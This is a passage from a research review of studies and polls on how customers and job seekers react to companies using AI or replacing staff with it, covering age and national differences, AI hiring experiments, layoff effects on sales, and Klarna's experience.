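Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) may help explain this. They found that consumers expect algorithms to maximise some measured outcome, and object to this when a decision involves a moral trade-off. People also objected to human employees who had been trained to decide in the same way, so they disliked the method itself, which they expected more from algorithms. A sick customer may hope that a claims handler will make an exception and expect that an algorithm will not, whereas few people hope for an exception on a taxi fare.

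Customers accept that a machine doesn't care about them when they want a rule applied evenly, but not when they want somebody to consider their particular needs. This also fits the slider experiment, where people were content for AI to enforce ethical rules but preferred a human to write them. It is still an interpretation, because none of these researchers compared a taxi fare with an insurance claim in the same experiment.

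It is also unclear whether customers judge the AI's motives or the company's. When an AI sets a high price, customers may not see the AI as greedy, but they can still see the company that installed it that way. Participants in both Castelo's and Belanche's studies thought about the company behind the AI. Garvey's advice to have an AI deliver bad news may work only as long as customers think about the AI and not the company using it.

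### Have newer systems changed this?

Most of the evidence on embarrassment, offers and applications is dated. It comes from studies published in 2022 and 2023, which represented the machine with a Pepper robot, a cartoon called Sam or just the word "algorithm". The experiments on warmth and ethical checks are recent, but their participants only read about an AI. No customers in any of these studies talked to a current model, so the studies can't show whether people would still rate a bot lower for greeting them if it conversed well.

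The newer results show that the underlying beliefs have survived the arrival of ChatGPT. People who read about robots in restaurants and hotels still wanted staff to do the welcoming, and many still believed AI had no hidden motives. In the slider experiment, 35% of those who considered the rule-enforcing job gave AI's lack of hidden motives as a reason for their answer, unprompted.

AI that converses better could weaken those beliefs, but that wouldn't always benefit companies. If customers treat a fluent voice agent as a person, its welcome and congratulations should mean more to them. But they may also feel judged when they ask it for an embarrassing product, such as haemorrhoid cream, and blame it for a steep fare increase.

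## How do reactions differ by age and country?

The common belief that older customers object to service bots and younger ones don't is partly right. But young adults were the harshest critics of AI in advertising in 2026, even though younger people know the technology better. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew survey of 5,119 people, reports that 66% of US adults under 30 use chatbots such as ChatGPT, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over.

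### Younger customers are more open to bots, but most want a person

The clearest support for the assumption that older people are more negative comes from an old poll. In SurveyMonkey's *Consumers push back against AI in customer service*, 72% of Americans aged 65 and over had negative feelings about companies using AI in the customer experience, compared with 58% of those aged 35 to 64 and 41% of those aged 18 to 34. SurveyMonkey dates the poll to 17–19 April without giving a year, but it describes generative AI tools as just arriving on the market, so the year was almost certainly 2023. Age may not explain the whole gap, because older Americans are more likely to be white, and white adults were more negative (64%) than Black (40%) or Hispanic adults (39%).

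A newer poll found a much smaller difference. In December 2025, SurveyMonkey asked 2,017 Americans whether they would prefer AI or a person if both were equally fast and good. According to SurveyMonkey's *Customer service trends & statistics for 2026*, 14% of Gen Z (people born from about 1997) preferred AI, compared with 11% of Millennials, 7% of Gen X and 4% of baby boomers. Gen Z was over three times as likely as boomers to prefer AI, but about six in seven Gen Z respondents did not. The article's figures need some care because it mixes in undated ones from the older poll. It also says 79% strongly prefer a human, but gives 70% for women and 60% for men, which can't average to 79%.

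A larger survey had similar results. CX Dive reports that HubSpot and SurveyMonkey asked 15,000 consumers in seven countries, and four in five preferred human support even if the outcome and waiting time were the same. A SurveyMonkey researcher said younger consumers were only "slightly more open" to AI.

Other companies have found far higher figures among young adults. Ballard, in *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1*, reports that 59% of 18- to 34-year-olds in Verint's survey preferred AI, while up to 77% of older groups preferred humans. Decagon, which sells AI agents for customer service, found that 86% of respondents aged 18 to 44 said they would prefer AI if it met conditions such as being faster and more accurate, according to Chain Store Age.

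| Poll | What people were to assume about the AI | Age group | Would prefer AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyMonkey | As fast and as good as a person | Gen Z | 14% |
| Verint | Nothing | 18 to 34 | 59% |
| Decagon | Faster, more accurate and more available | 18 to 44 | 86% |

AI did worse when SurveyMonkey promised respondents equal service than when Verint made no promise. Many young people probably choose a bot mainly because they expect it to be quicker, and SurveyMonkey's question removed that reason. The samples also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

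Young customers have also become warier of bots. Ballard reports that the preference for a human rose by 18% in a year among 18- to 34-year-olds, compared with 5% overall. It reached 41%, up from about 35% if the 18% is relative, or from 23% if it means percentage points. Ballard blames bots that don't work, and 93% of the young people who preferred a human said they would switch to an automated service that could fully resolve their issue. The figure was 88% for those aged 35 to 54 and 69% overall, so it must have been well below 69% among older people. Smart Customer Service's *U.S. Customers' Experiences with and Opinions of AI in Customer Service* reports that around half of those aged 55 and over would always prefer a human agent. A better bot may therefore win over most young sceptics but fewer older ones, whose objection looks more like a label effect.

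Parloa's survey seems to contradict this, but it asked a different question. Verint asked people who prefer humans whether they would switch, while Parloa asked whether people would keep using an automated system that reliably solved their problems. Nearly 90% of people aged 60 and over said they would, 6.4 points more than the average for younger groups, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Older consumers most loyal to AI customer service* (2026). Older customers may be reluctant to try a bot but also reluctant to give up one that works. Fewer of them have had automated service work for them. In the annual survey that Hospitality Net describes, only 34% of baby boomers had resolved a service problem without a human, compared with 54% of Gen Z.

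Young people's dislike of phone calls can also be mistaken for a preference for bots. In Britain, younger customers favour live chat and older ones the phone, according to YouGov's *A deep dive into British customer service preferences* (2025). Retail Times reports that 15% of Gen Z prefer live chat, compared with 2% of the Silent Generation, born before 1946. YouGov counted chatbots separately, and only 1% of Britons prefer them, though 18% use them. Many young customers who avoid the phone may be happy to type to a member of staff.

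A bad support chatbot may hurt a company's image more among older customers. In SurveyMonkey's December poll, 81% of baby boomers said a negative support experience greatly affects their view of a company, compared with 59% of Gen Z.

### Young adults dislike AI adverts most

The age pattern changes when people judge a company's adverts. In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 66% of those aged 18 to 29 viewed businesses' use of AI to create adverts negatively. The share fell to 51% at ages 30 to 44 and 38% at 45 to 59, then rose to 46% at 60 and over. In July, YouGov (2026) asked 2,012 British adults about adverts with AI-generated actors. Large majorities of both younger and older adults said they would trust a brand less for using them (83% of those aged 18 to 34 and 74% of those over 55).

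Young Americans have also become more negative about AI in general. The share of those aged 18 to 29 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in the last year.

Whether young adults are more negative about AI than older people depends on the question. Gottfried and colleagues report that 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative impact on society, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Almost the same share of each group expects a positive impact (14% and 15%), but more of the older group are unsure (21% against 8%). Excluding unsure respondents, the negative shares are about 52% and 44%, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that in a June Pew survey, 59% of those aged 65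 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47% of those aged 50 to 64.

### Why might the young accept bots but not AI adverts?

Timing explains some of the contrast, since SurveyMonkey's 2023 poll predates most of the change in young people's opinion. But the Verint and Gallup polls are both from 2026 and still have opposite results.

Young customers may be readier to use a bot because they are more at ease with the technology. That can't explain their dislike of AI adverts, because the age group that uses chatbots most is also the one most likely to expect harm from AI. People who say they know more about AI are more likely to be very excited about it, and also more likely to be very concerned. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 Americans, 12% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very excited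 about it and 50% were very concerned. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 3% and 31%. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that in a Johns Hopkins poll, the people who viewed AI most positively shared the general wish for a legal right to deal with a person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices.

Fear about work may also help explain why younger people object more to AI adverts, but a general belief that jobs will disappear does not. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to mean fewer jobs had risen from 61% to 73% in two years. Quinnipiac found 81% among Gen Z and 66% among baby boomers. In Gallup's survey, however, people aged 45 to 59 were more likely than those under 30 to expect fewer jobs (84% against 75%), yet far less likely to object to AI adverts.

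Young people may be thinking of their own prospects instead. Among Americans with jobs, however, 26% of Gen Z told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about AI making their job obsolete, about the same as Gen X (25%) and less than Millennials (34%) or baby boomers (35%). Only 800 employed people took part, so each group is small. The question also left out students and others looking for a first job, who may have the most to fear. In another poll, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, Axios reports. The data suggest that fear of losing a current job isn't the main explanation, but they don't rule out fear of never getting a good one.

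Young adults' objection to AI in business goes beyond replacing performers. In Gallup's advertising poll, 73% of those aged 18 to 29 said it was unacceptable for businesses to create people or voices with AI, compared with 62% of all adults. The young were also less accepting of every other use Gallup asked about, including AI that helps employees brainstorm or write early drafts, which three quarters of all adults accepted. The kind of work may still matter, and young adults might feel more strongly about actors and artists than about call handlers.

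Adverts also differ from customer service in that a bot may save the customer a wait, while a viewer gains nothing from an AI-generated actor. None of these polls compares the same people's answers to the same question about a service bot and an AI actor, so they can't separate sympathy for creative workers from the lack of any benefit to the viewer. They also don't compare how people of different ages react to a company that dismissed its service staff but kept its service as good as before, so it is unknown whether the replacement effect varies with age.

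### Four attitudes to service robots

Polls that split people into those for and against AI hide two other groups. In *Societal attitudes toward service robots*, Yoganathan, Osburg and colleagues (2025) analysed 89,541 records from 2012 to 2024, about 92% of them from European Commission surveys in 29 countries in 2012, 2014 and 2017. Respondents said whether they agreed that robots help people, do hard or dangerous jobs, steal people's jobs and need careful management.

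The researchers used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group. Four groups fitted the answers best:

| Attitude | Risks people see | Benefits people see |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Low | High |
| Negative | High | Low |
| Ambivalent | High | High |
| Indifferent | Low | Low |

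Fewer than 20% of people were negative, and the ambivalent and indifferent groups together outnumbered the other two. The same four attitudes appeared in all three years, though individuals may have changed their opinions.

Women were more likely than men to be in one of the three less positive groups, and frequent internet users and people who had already used robots were less likely to be in one. The analysis also included age, but Yoganathan and colleagues name sex, internet use and experience with robots as the predictors. These three factors did little to predict which of the less positive groups a person belonged to.

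Psychological needs were better predictors of people's reactions. In a survey of 950 Americans, each extra point on a scale of desire for contact with service staff was associated with about 2.3 times the odds of a negative rather than a positive reaction. People who wanted more contact were also more likely to be ambivalent, but not clearly more likely to be indifferent. The need to feel competent with technology made no detectable difference. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people reject robots mainly because they can't work them, so a simpler bot may not resolve older customers' complaints.

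These attitudes also predicted reactions to a real encounter. The researchers had 301 Australians look for a London hotel with the help of a humanlike figure on a screen. Afterwards, people with a negative attitude felt most uncomfortable about dealing with such a robot again, followed by ambivalent people, while indifferent people had no notable reaction. Customers who expect little from a robot may therefore be easier to serve than those who see both great promise and great danger in it. An analysis of 4,696 reviews of robot hotels ranked the groups in the same order, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers used the hotel ratings to help sort reviewers into the groups.

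Most of the records predate ChatGPT and concern robots in general, so the groups may be quite different in size for today's service bots. The need for human contact is less likely to have changed with the technology.

### Differences by income and country

Richer Americans are more excited about AI in general, but in one poll they were more negative about its use in customer service. Quinnipiac found that 52% of people in households earning over $200,000 were excited about AI, compared with 29% of those in households earning under $50,000. Among those with jobs, 62% of the richer group used AI at work, compared with 11% of the poorer group. In SurveyMonkey's 2023 poll, 61% of people with household incomes of $50,000 or more felt negative about AI in the customer experience, compared with 48% of those with less. Well-paid people may like AI as a tool they control but still expect a person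 to serve them, though the difference could also reflect the three years between the polls.

Britons are unusually wary of AI. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that products and services that use AI make 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries in the 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor survey. Only 29% of Britons are excited by them, while across all the countries people are almost evenly split between excitement and nervousness. Ipsos asked about AI products and services in general, not about companies that replace staff. Still, McLeay and colleagues' airline experiment used only British participants, so its results may overstate the penalty in countries where people are more relaxed about AI.

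National averages can also make countries look more different than they are. In the European surveys that Yoganathan and colleagues used, differences between countries accounted for less than 7% of the variation in answers to each of the four questions about robots, and the rest was between people in the same country. At least up to 2017, a company expanding into another European country would have found much the same mix of enthusiasts and sceptics there as at home.

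The age pattern also varies by country. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a January survey of 2,010 Australians, in which 54% of those aged 60 and over said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 45% of those under 30. Only 19% of the older group thought the benefits were greater, compared with 41% of the younger group. Yet among people in work, 33% of those under 30 felt that AI put their own job at risk, compared with 13% of those aged 60 and over. Young Australians were thus more favourable to AI despite being more worried about their jobs, which is further evidence that this worry alone doesn't make young people unfavourable to AI.

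## Do job seekers avoid companies that replace staff with AI?

Job seekers have a more personal reason than customers to worry about a company that has replaced staff with AI, because the next job to go could be theirs. But someone who turns down an employer "because of AI" could be objecting to any of three things:

- the employer uses AI to assess applicants
- its staff use AI at work
- it has replaced staff with AI.

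Most research covers only the use of AI to assess applicants. It is a poor guide to how job seekers view other uses of AI, since someone may hate talking to an AI interviewer and still want an employer that provides good AI tools.

### When AI picks the candidates

*AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers. Some were told that AI had matched them with a job, some were told that a human had, and the rest were not told who had. Participation was about a quarter lower in the AI group than in either of the other groups.

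*Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching* (Bana and Boudreau, 2023), which appears to be an earlier draft, describes the set-up in more detail. Students at an American university received an email encouraging them to apply for one of eight short-term jobs. The employer had chosen keywords and an algorithm had matched them to LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could truthfully credit the recommendation to either the employer or the algorithm. Overall, 8.2% of students clicked on the link to the job. Crediting the algorithm lowered the chance of a click by 2.3 percentage points, a difference of roughly 35 clicks with about 1,500 students in each group.

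It is less clear who withdrew. In the draft, clicks fell by 4.8 points among students outside science, technology, engineering and maths and 1.5 points among students in those fields, but the difference could be due to chance. The current version emphasises what people expected of AI, including how well it would match them and how many rivals they would face. These expectations were most closely tied to participation among people with technical backgrounds, so ignorance of the technology probably doesn't fully explain the withdrawals.

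An algorithm can send the same invitation to thousands of people, so its invitation may be worth less to a job seeker. If job seekers stayed away because they expected more competition, they did not necessarily think less of the employer.

Three vignette experiments measured opinions of the employer directly. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Resume Screening on Applicants' Perceptions*, participants read a job advert from an invented company, ToliOrg. Some were told that AI software would screen their CVs, and others that the human resources team would. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they expected ToliOrg to treat people as objects, how attractive it was as an employer, and how likely they were to speak badly of it. The table shows how AI screening changed these ratings.

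| Participants | Treats people as objects | Attractive employer | Would speak badly of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 249 people recruited on social media | +0.75 | −0.46 | +0.58 |
| 210 people recruited on social media | +0.76 | −0.62 | +0.86 |
| 392 American job seekers | +0.58 | −0.60 | +0.56 |

The company's appeal as an employer fell about as much as customers' ratings of Castelo's companies did when a bot served them. But the wording favoured the human resources team, which promised an "in-depth screening", over the software, which would "automatically select candidates". Some participants may have preferred the more careful screening, whether people or software did it.

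In the second and third experiments, participants also learned whether they had reached the next stage. AI screening hurt ToliOrg about equally whether they had or not, whereas Yalcin and colleagues found that an algorithm's decision mainly put off the people it accepted. Job seekers may care less about feeling chosen than country club members do, because they also want to know how the company will treat them as employees.

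### AI interviews for real jobs

Applicants reacted much less negatively when AI interviewed them for real jobs. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent said at the start of the call that it was an AI. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and decided whether to make an offer.

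| Share of all applications in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

These are relative increases of 12%, 18% and 17%. In the latest version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

The higher offer rate reflects recruiters' decisions rather than applicants' views of the AI. The AI covered more topics on average, which may have given recruiters more information. Applicants reacted similarly to AI and human interviews in most respects. About 92% of those with an offer accepted it after an AI interview and 94% after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. Applicants were about equally willing to recommend the recruitment firm to a friend, giving scores of 8.97 out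 of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one. They found the AI less natural, but fewer reported gender discrimination (3.3% compared with 6.0%). Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, so the ratings are less reliable than the hiring figures.

In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems. The AI group still had more job starts, even though its figures include these failed interviews.

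Among applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI. But the AI called those who did not choose within a certain time, explained how it worked and then asked for their choice. This gave the AI a chance to persuade applicants, which human recruiters did not have. Jabarian points out in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that the AI was always available, so convenience may also have helped. Most applicants were therefore willing to talk to an AI, but they might not prefer one if a person were just as easy to reach.

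Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* uses the same experiment to model what happens if employers treat that choice as information about the applicant. In the model, employers hire more accurately, but weaker applicants are worse off. If applicants suspected this, some might ask for a human to look more confident.

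Applicants reacted far worse to interviews with no interviewer. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real tech jobs in the United States and randomly varied the next step for the 3,296 applicants.

| Next step | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 85% |
| Live online interview with a person | 68% |
| Record answers to set questions, with no interviewer | 40% |

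The live interview group had only 94 people, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The employer also lost good applicants. Among those with a degree, 41% completed the recorded interview, compared with 67% for the live one.

Avery and colleagues also told some people in the recorded group that AI would evaluate their answers, and others that the hiring team would. The two groups differed by only 3 points, which could be chance. The recorded format put people off far more than the AI did. In a separate vignette experiment with 606 people, participants thought that recorded interviews were less fair and that employers invited more candidates to them. As in the matching experiment, applicants may infer from a cheap process that they have many rivals.

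The AI in the Philippines could ask follow-up questions and answer the applicant's own, which may be why it avoided such a drop. Length may also matter. For *Better Together* (2025), researchers invited 4,323 applicants for real jobs to an AI interview with follow-up questions, and only 1,108, or about 26%, completed it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, compared with 10 to 20 for a full interview in the Philippines. No group was offered an equally long interview with a person, so we can't tell how many of those who didn't complete it were avoiding the AI and how many didn't have the time.

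### Who makes the final decision

In the Philippines, applicants knew that a human would decide whether to hire them, which may have mattered a great deal. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems with randomly varied features. Each person made eight choices.

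| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that people choose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision instead of AI | 27.2 points |
| Rejected applicants can ask a human to look again | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| An independent body checks the system for bias | 6.8 points |

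An AI that decides alone and wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants would therefore be roughly as popular as a system with a human decision-maker that wrongly rejects 30%. Fewer wrongful rejections can make up for the lack of a human decision-maker, but the reduction has to be large.

Job seekers valued the right to a second look about equally whether the system made few mistakes or many. If they wanted it only to correct errors, they should have valued it more when errors were common. Wang and colleagues suggest that people partly value such rights for their own sake. But participants had to choose one of the two systems, so the results don't show how many people a bad system would drive away.

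*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants wrote a job application and then decided whether to submit it, with real money at stake. When ChatGPT alone evaluated applications, the share who applied was 4.6 percentage points lower among women and 3.2 points lower among men than when a human evaluated them. Some participants were also put off when a human and ChatGPT shared the evaluation, so adding a human may reduce the reluctance without removing it.

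People who disliked competition accounted for most of the drop. ChatGPT gave its highest scores to women in that group, but they applied least often. So an employer that announces AI screening could lose some of the people the AI would have rated best. The effect may depend on the setting. Irlenbusch and colleagues also cite an earlier field study in which AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants for tech jobs.

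These effects are much smaller than polls suggest. In a 2023 Pew poll that Wang and colleagues cite, about two thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Many of them would presumably still apply for a job they wanted.

### What the polls add

Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software, found that 38% of candidates had withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview (Burleigh, 2026, *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round*). Another 12% said they would. The 38% sounds far worse than the 5% of interviews in the Philippines that ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI.

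However, the 38% counts people who had *ever* withdrawn, and someone looking for work may go through many hiring rounds. If the chance of quitting each AI interview is 5%, the chance of quitting at least one in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The two figures may therefore describe much the same behaviour, although the Greenhouse figure also includes people who withdrew before the interview began.

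Greenhouse's chief people officer, Sharawn Tipton, says the problem is the bad experiences that bad AI causes, not AI itself. About 51% of candidates who completed an AI interview never heard back or were still waiting to hear. But the report had no comparable figure for human interviewers, who also leave candidates without an answer.

A survey by the employment company Globalization Partners (G-P) asked about employers' use of AI more broadly. Human Resources Director's *Can a company's AI strategy turn off talent?* (2026) reports that 58% of employees would turn down a job if the company's AI values and ethical standards did not match their own. Yet 73% want their next employer to make AI and other new technology a core part of how it operates. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% gave both answers, because the figures add up to 131%.

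The answers are compatible because a worker's values can clash with a company's over its refusal to use AI or over how it uses AI. A programmer might refuse to work for a company that bans AI tools, while a designer might refuse to work for one that uses AI to imitate artists without paying them. Someone can also want AI to help them do their job but object to AI doing it in their place. G-P's head of human resources, Laura Maffucci, makes a similar distinction between "superficial automation" and "meaningful human/AI collaboration". We therefore can't read the 58% as the share of workers who would avoid a company that replaces staff, and the 73% doesn't show that workers approve of such a company.

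### Employers that have already replaced staff

The closest evidence on employers that have cut jobs is Resume Genius' *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026). The company, which sells CV-writing software, surveyed 1,000 Americans who had been laid off in the previous two years. When asked about their plans, 22% said they would avoid employers that had recently made layoffs. These people have fresh reasons to resent layoffs, so the share among all job seekers is probably lower.

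The 22% covers layoffs for any reason, so it doesn't show whether AI layoffs make a company less attractive than other layoffs do. Although 53% of respondents thought AI had played a part in their own layoff, only 22% had heard this from their employer. Many job seekers will be just as unsure why another company cut its staff.

Customers in the surveys and experiments on layoffs seemed to mind job cuts more than the technology behind them. Job seekers might care more about the technology, because a company that cut jobs when orders fell may stop when orders recover, while one that has found AI can do the work has a reason to cut more. But the company using AI may be in better financial health, and an engineer may not feel threatened by a company that replaced its call handlers.

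A researcher could test why job seekers might avoid these companies by showing them identical adverts from a company that had kept its staff, cut jobs as orders fell, or replaced people with AI. The researcher could also vary whether the lost jobs were like the one advertised. If people mainly fear for their own security, they should avoid the company most when it had automated jobs like the one advertised, whereas the type of job should matter less if they object on moral grounds.

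Many workers fear for their own jobs. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that American workers see, on average, a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. But the researchers detected no significant effect of the technology's spread on job postings or layoffs in the most exposed occupations. Job seekers who believe that every employer will soon replace staff with AI may see little point in avoiding one that already has.

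### Does a weak job market hide reluctance?

People who need work may apply to employers they dislike. Suppose a job seeker would want an extra $2,000 a year to join a company that had replaced staff with AI. If their next best job pays $5,000 less, they will still join. If a stronger job market narrows the difference to $1,000, they will take the other job. Their opinion of the company is the same in both cases, but an observer could detect it only in the second.

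In the study from the Philippines, over 90% of applicants with an offer accepted it, whether a person or an AI had interviewed them. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month, while the minimum wage ranged from $125 to $260 depending on the area, so some applicants may have disliked the AI but wanted the job too much to refuse.

Most applicants who could choose between an AI and a human interviewer chose the AI. Needing a job doesn't easily explain that choice, unless they thought the AI would improve their chances. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of those interviewed by AI were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of those interviewed by a person. But a month is too short to show whether they would leave once they found a better job.

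Burleigh describes the American labour market as "intensely competitive", yet more than a third of candidates in the Greenhouse poll had walked away from an AI interview. Those who walked away may have other options. If they are also the most able, an employer could receive plenty of applications and still lose the people it most wants. The evidence for this is mixed. In the Philippines, applicants with higher test scores were more likely to choose a human interviewer, but in the American tech experiment, recorded interviews put off people with degrees about as much as people without them.

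Researchers could measure hidden reluctance by offering different wages for the same job and checking how much extra pay makes up for the employer's use of AI. Bana and Boudreau's experiment had the elements needed for this, because they randomly varied both the advertised wage, between $16 and $28 an hour, and the source of the recommendation. Repeating such a test in strong and weak job markets would show whether employers that seem to face no recruitment penalty for replacing staff would struggle to recruit when workers have more choice.

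## Do customers act on their disapproval?

Carmakers tend to sell fewer cars after they announce layoffs. Landsman and Stremersch followed 20 brands in nine countries between 2000 and 2015. In the year after an announcement, a brand's sales in the country that lost the jobs were on average 6.6% lower than in the year before, and they fell in two thirds of the 205 cases.

Some of these companies probably cut jobs because demand was already falling. To allow for this, the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that experienced an event with the change over the same period in a group that didn't. If Mazda announced layoffs in Germany but not in Austria, for example, they could compare how its sales changed in the two countries. They also adjusted for how much of its factories' capacity each brand was using, because a company that closes a plant may have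 fewer cars to sell.

The researchers estimate that sales were 8.7% lower than they would have been without the announcement. Sales also responded 9.8% less to advertising and 19.2% more to price. If a 10% price rise used to reduce a brand's sales by 5%, it would now reduce them by about 6%. The price result is less reliable than the advertising result, because parts of it disappeared when the researchers tried simpler models.

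Customers' disapproval may explain only part of the 8.7%. The brands spent 16% less on advertising than the model predicted, which would have lowered sales whatever customers thought of the layoffs. The estimate also assumes that, without the layoffs, customers would have responded to the brands as they had before. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this ignores any later change in the comparison countries. If a brand was losing its appeal everywhere, the 8.7% would wrongly include some of that loss.

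These layoffs are still useful evidence about the replacement effect, because most of them affected factory workers whom customers never meet. Buyers can't have been reacting to a bot or to slower phone service. Landsman and Stremersch suggest that buyers may have thought the layoffs were unfair, or may have worried that a struggling carmaker would not be around to honour its warranty. Sales figures can't separate these two reasons.

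In the adjusted figures, the fall was larger when the company gave a reason other than weak demand, such as efficiency (9.9% compared with 7.9%). In the unadjusted figures it was smaller (5.8% compared with 7.1%), so the difference depends on the model. The adjusted result points towards unfairness as the cause, since customers have less reason to worry about the future of a company whose sales are healthy. Layoffs due to AI would usually be among those not blamed on weak demand.

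### How long the damage lasts

Customers' opinions of a brand seem to recover quickly. *The effects of mass layoffs on a brand* (Wolf, 2023) describes research in which brand strength fell by an average of 18% after a layoff announcement and recovered after about seven weeks. Companies that already had a good image suffered less.

A dip this short can't easily explain the lost car sales. To lower a whole year's sales by 8.7%, a seven-week dip would have to cut sales by about 65% while it lasted. Either car buyers stay away long after the brand's image has recovered, or much of the fall has other causes.

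The two teams also give companies conflicting advice. Landsman and Stremersch suggest a company might advertise more after layoffs, to make up for each advert's weaker effect. In the research Wolf describes, advertising made the damage to the brand worse, while public relations and news of good works reduced it. One of the researchers, Alexander Himme, says consumers see advertising as expensive, which looks bad when a company is dismissing people. Both could be right, because an advert can annoy some people and still sell cars to others.

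### AI patents, complaints and share prices

Neither of these studies singles out AI. *Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints* (Ma and Deng, 2026) does, but it covers companies that develop AI, which may not have replaced any staff. The researchers counted AI patents and consumer controversies at 379 large American companies from 2009 to 2021. Companies with more AI patents had more controversies the following year, even after the researchers adjusted for size, market value and industry.

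AI patents are an imperfect measure of replacing staff, since a company can patent an image-recognition system without dismissing anybody, or replace its call centre with a bot it bought. Companies with many AI patents may also attract controversy for other reasons, such as how they handle personal data. A few extreme cases could strongly affect the result, because the average was only 0.12 controversies a year but one company had 54 in a single year.

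Ma and Deng think that AI makes people feel threatened, which leads them to complain. In about two million Reddit posts and comments about ChatGPT from 2023, they found that complaints went together with fear, anger, disgust and disapproval. But the words they used to identify complaints include "scared", "angry" and "mad", so their measure of complaints was bound to overlap with their measure of emotions.

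Ma and Deng also ran two experiments. In the first, with 404 people, reading about a company's investment in AI did not significantly raise the intention to complain overall, though it did in one of the two AI groups (5.77 compared with 4.11). Ma and Deng say this group read about AI in products, but the text they print for it describes AI in "production and operational processes". They also seem to have swapped products and processes when they sorted the patents, counting a "device" as a process and a "method" as a product. Their conclusion that people complain more about AI in products than about AI in processes may therefore be reversed.

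Fotheringham and Wiles examined 153 announcements of customer service chatbots and found that share prices tended to rise, particularly at companies that sell to other businesses. Investors apparently expected the benefits to outweigh any lost custom. But they were guessing how customers would behave, and a company can announce a chatbot without announcing any layoffs.

### Klarna replaced staff and kept growing

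Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is probably the best-known company to have replaced service staff with AI. It introduced its AI agent in 2024, laid off staff and paused hiring, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, estimated that the agent could do the work of 853 employees, up from his estimate of 700 at the start of 2025, and said it had saved $60 million.

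CX Dive reports that Klarna's customer service costs fell from $0.32 per transaction in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, while customer satisfaction, by Klarna's account, held steady.

Klarna nevertheless brought people back. "Internally, we've focused too much on cost," Siemiatkowski said in February 2026, according to CX Foundation (2026), and promised that everyone who wanted to deal with a human could. Klarna recruited enthusiastic customers rather than simply rebuilding its old service team. They log on to answer questions when it suits them, much as Uber drivers choose when to work. Klarna uses AI for basic service and offers human help as a premium service.

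There is no sign that customers had been leaving Klarna. Klarna (2026) reported that revenue grew by 38% in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, according to the company's results, revenue rose by 27% and revenue per active customer by 24%. So most of the growth came from customers using Klarna more, which people who disapproved of the company would be unlikely to do. PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) reports that purchases through Klarna rose again in the third quarter, by 24% in the United States and 7% elsewhere.

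Klarna's shares fell 23% after its results for the end of 2025, but JPMorgan analysts blamed processing and funding costs and a weak outlook, Mukherjee reported.

Klarna therefore replaced staff without a visible loss of customers. It might have grown even faster with better service, but we can't compare it with a Klarna that kept its staff. Still, concern about quality explains its change of course better than public anger does. Siemiatkowski talked about cost and human contact, not about the people who had lost their jobs, and the AI agent was doing more work than before. Steady average satisfaction doesn't rule out a quality problem, because the average may hardly move if the bot handles simple questions faster but fails the few customers with a disputed payment.

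Klarna may also have found that it can sell human contact as a luxury, which would make the return of human agents both a correction and a new product.

### Duolingo and the boycott

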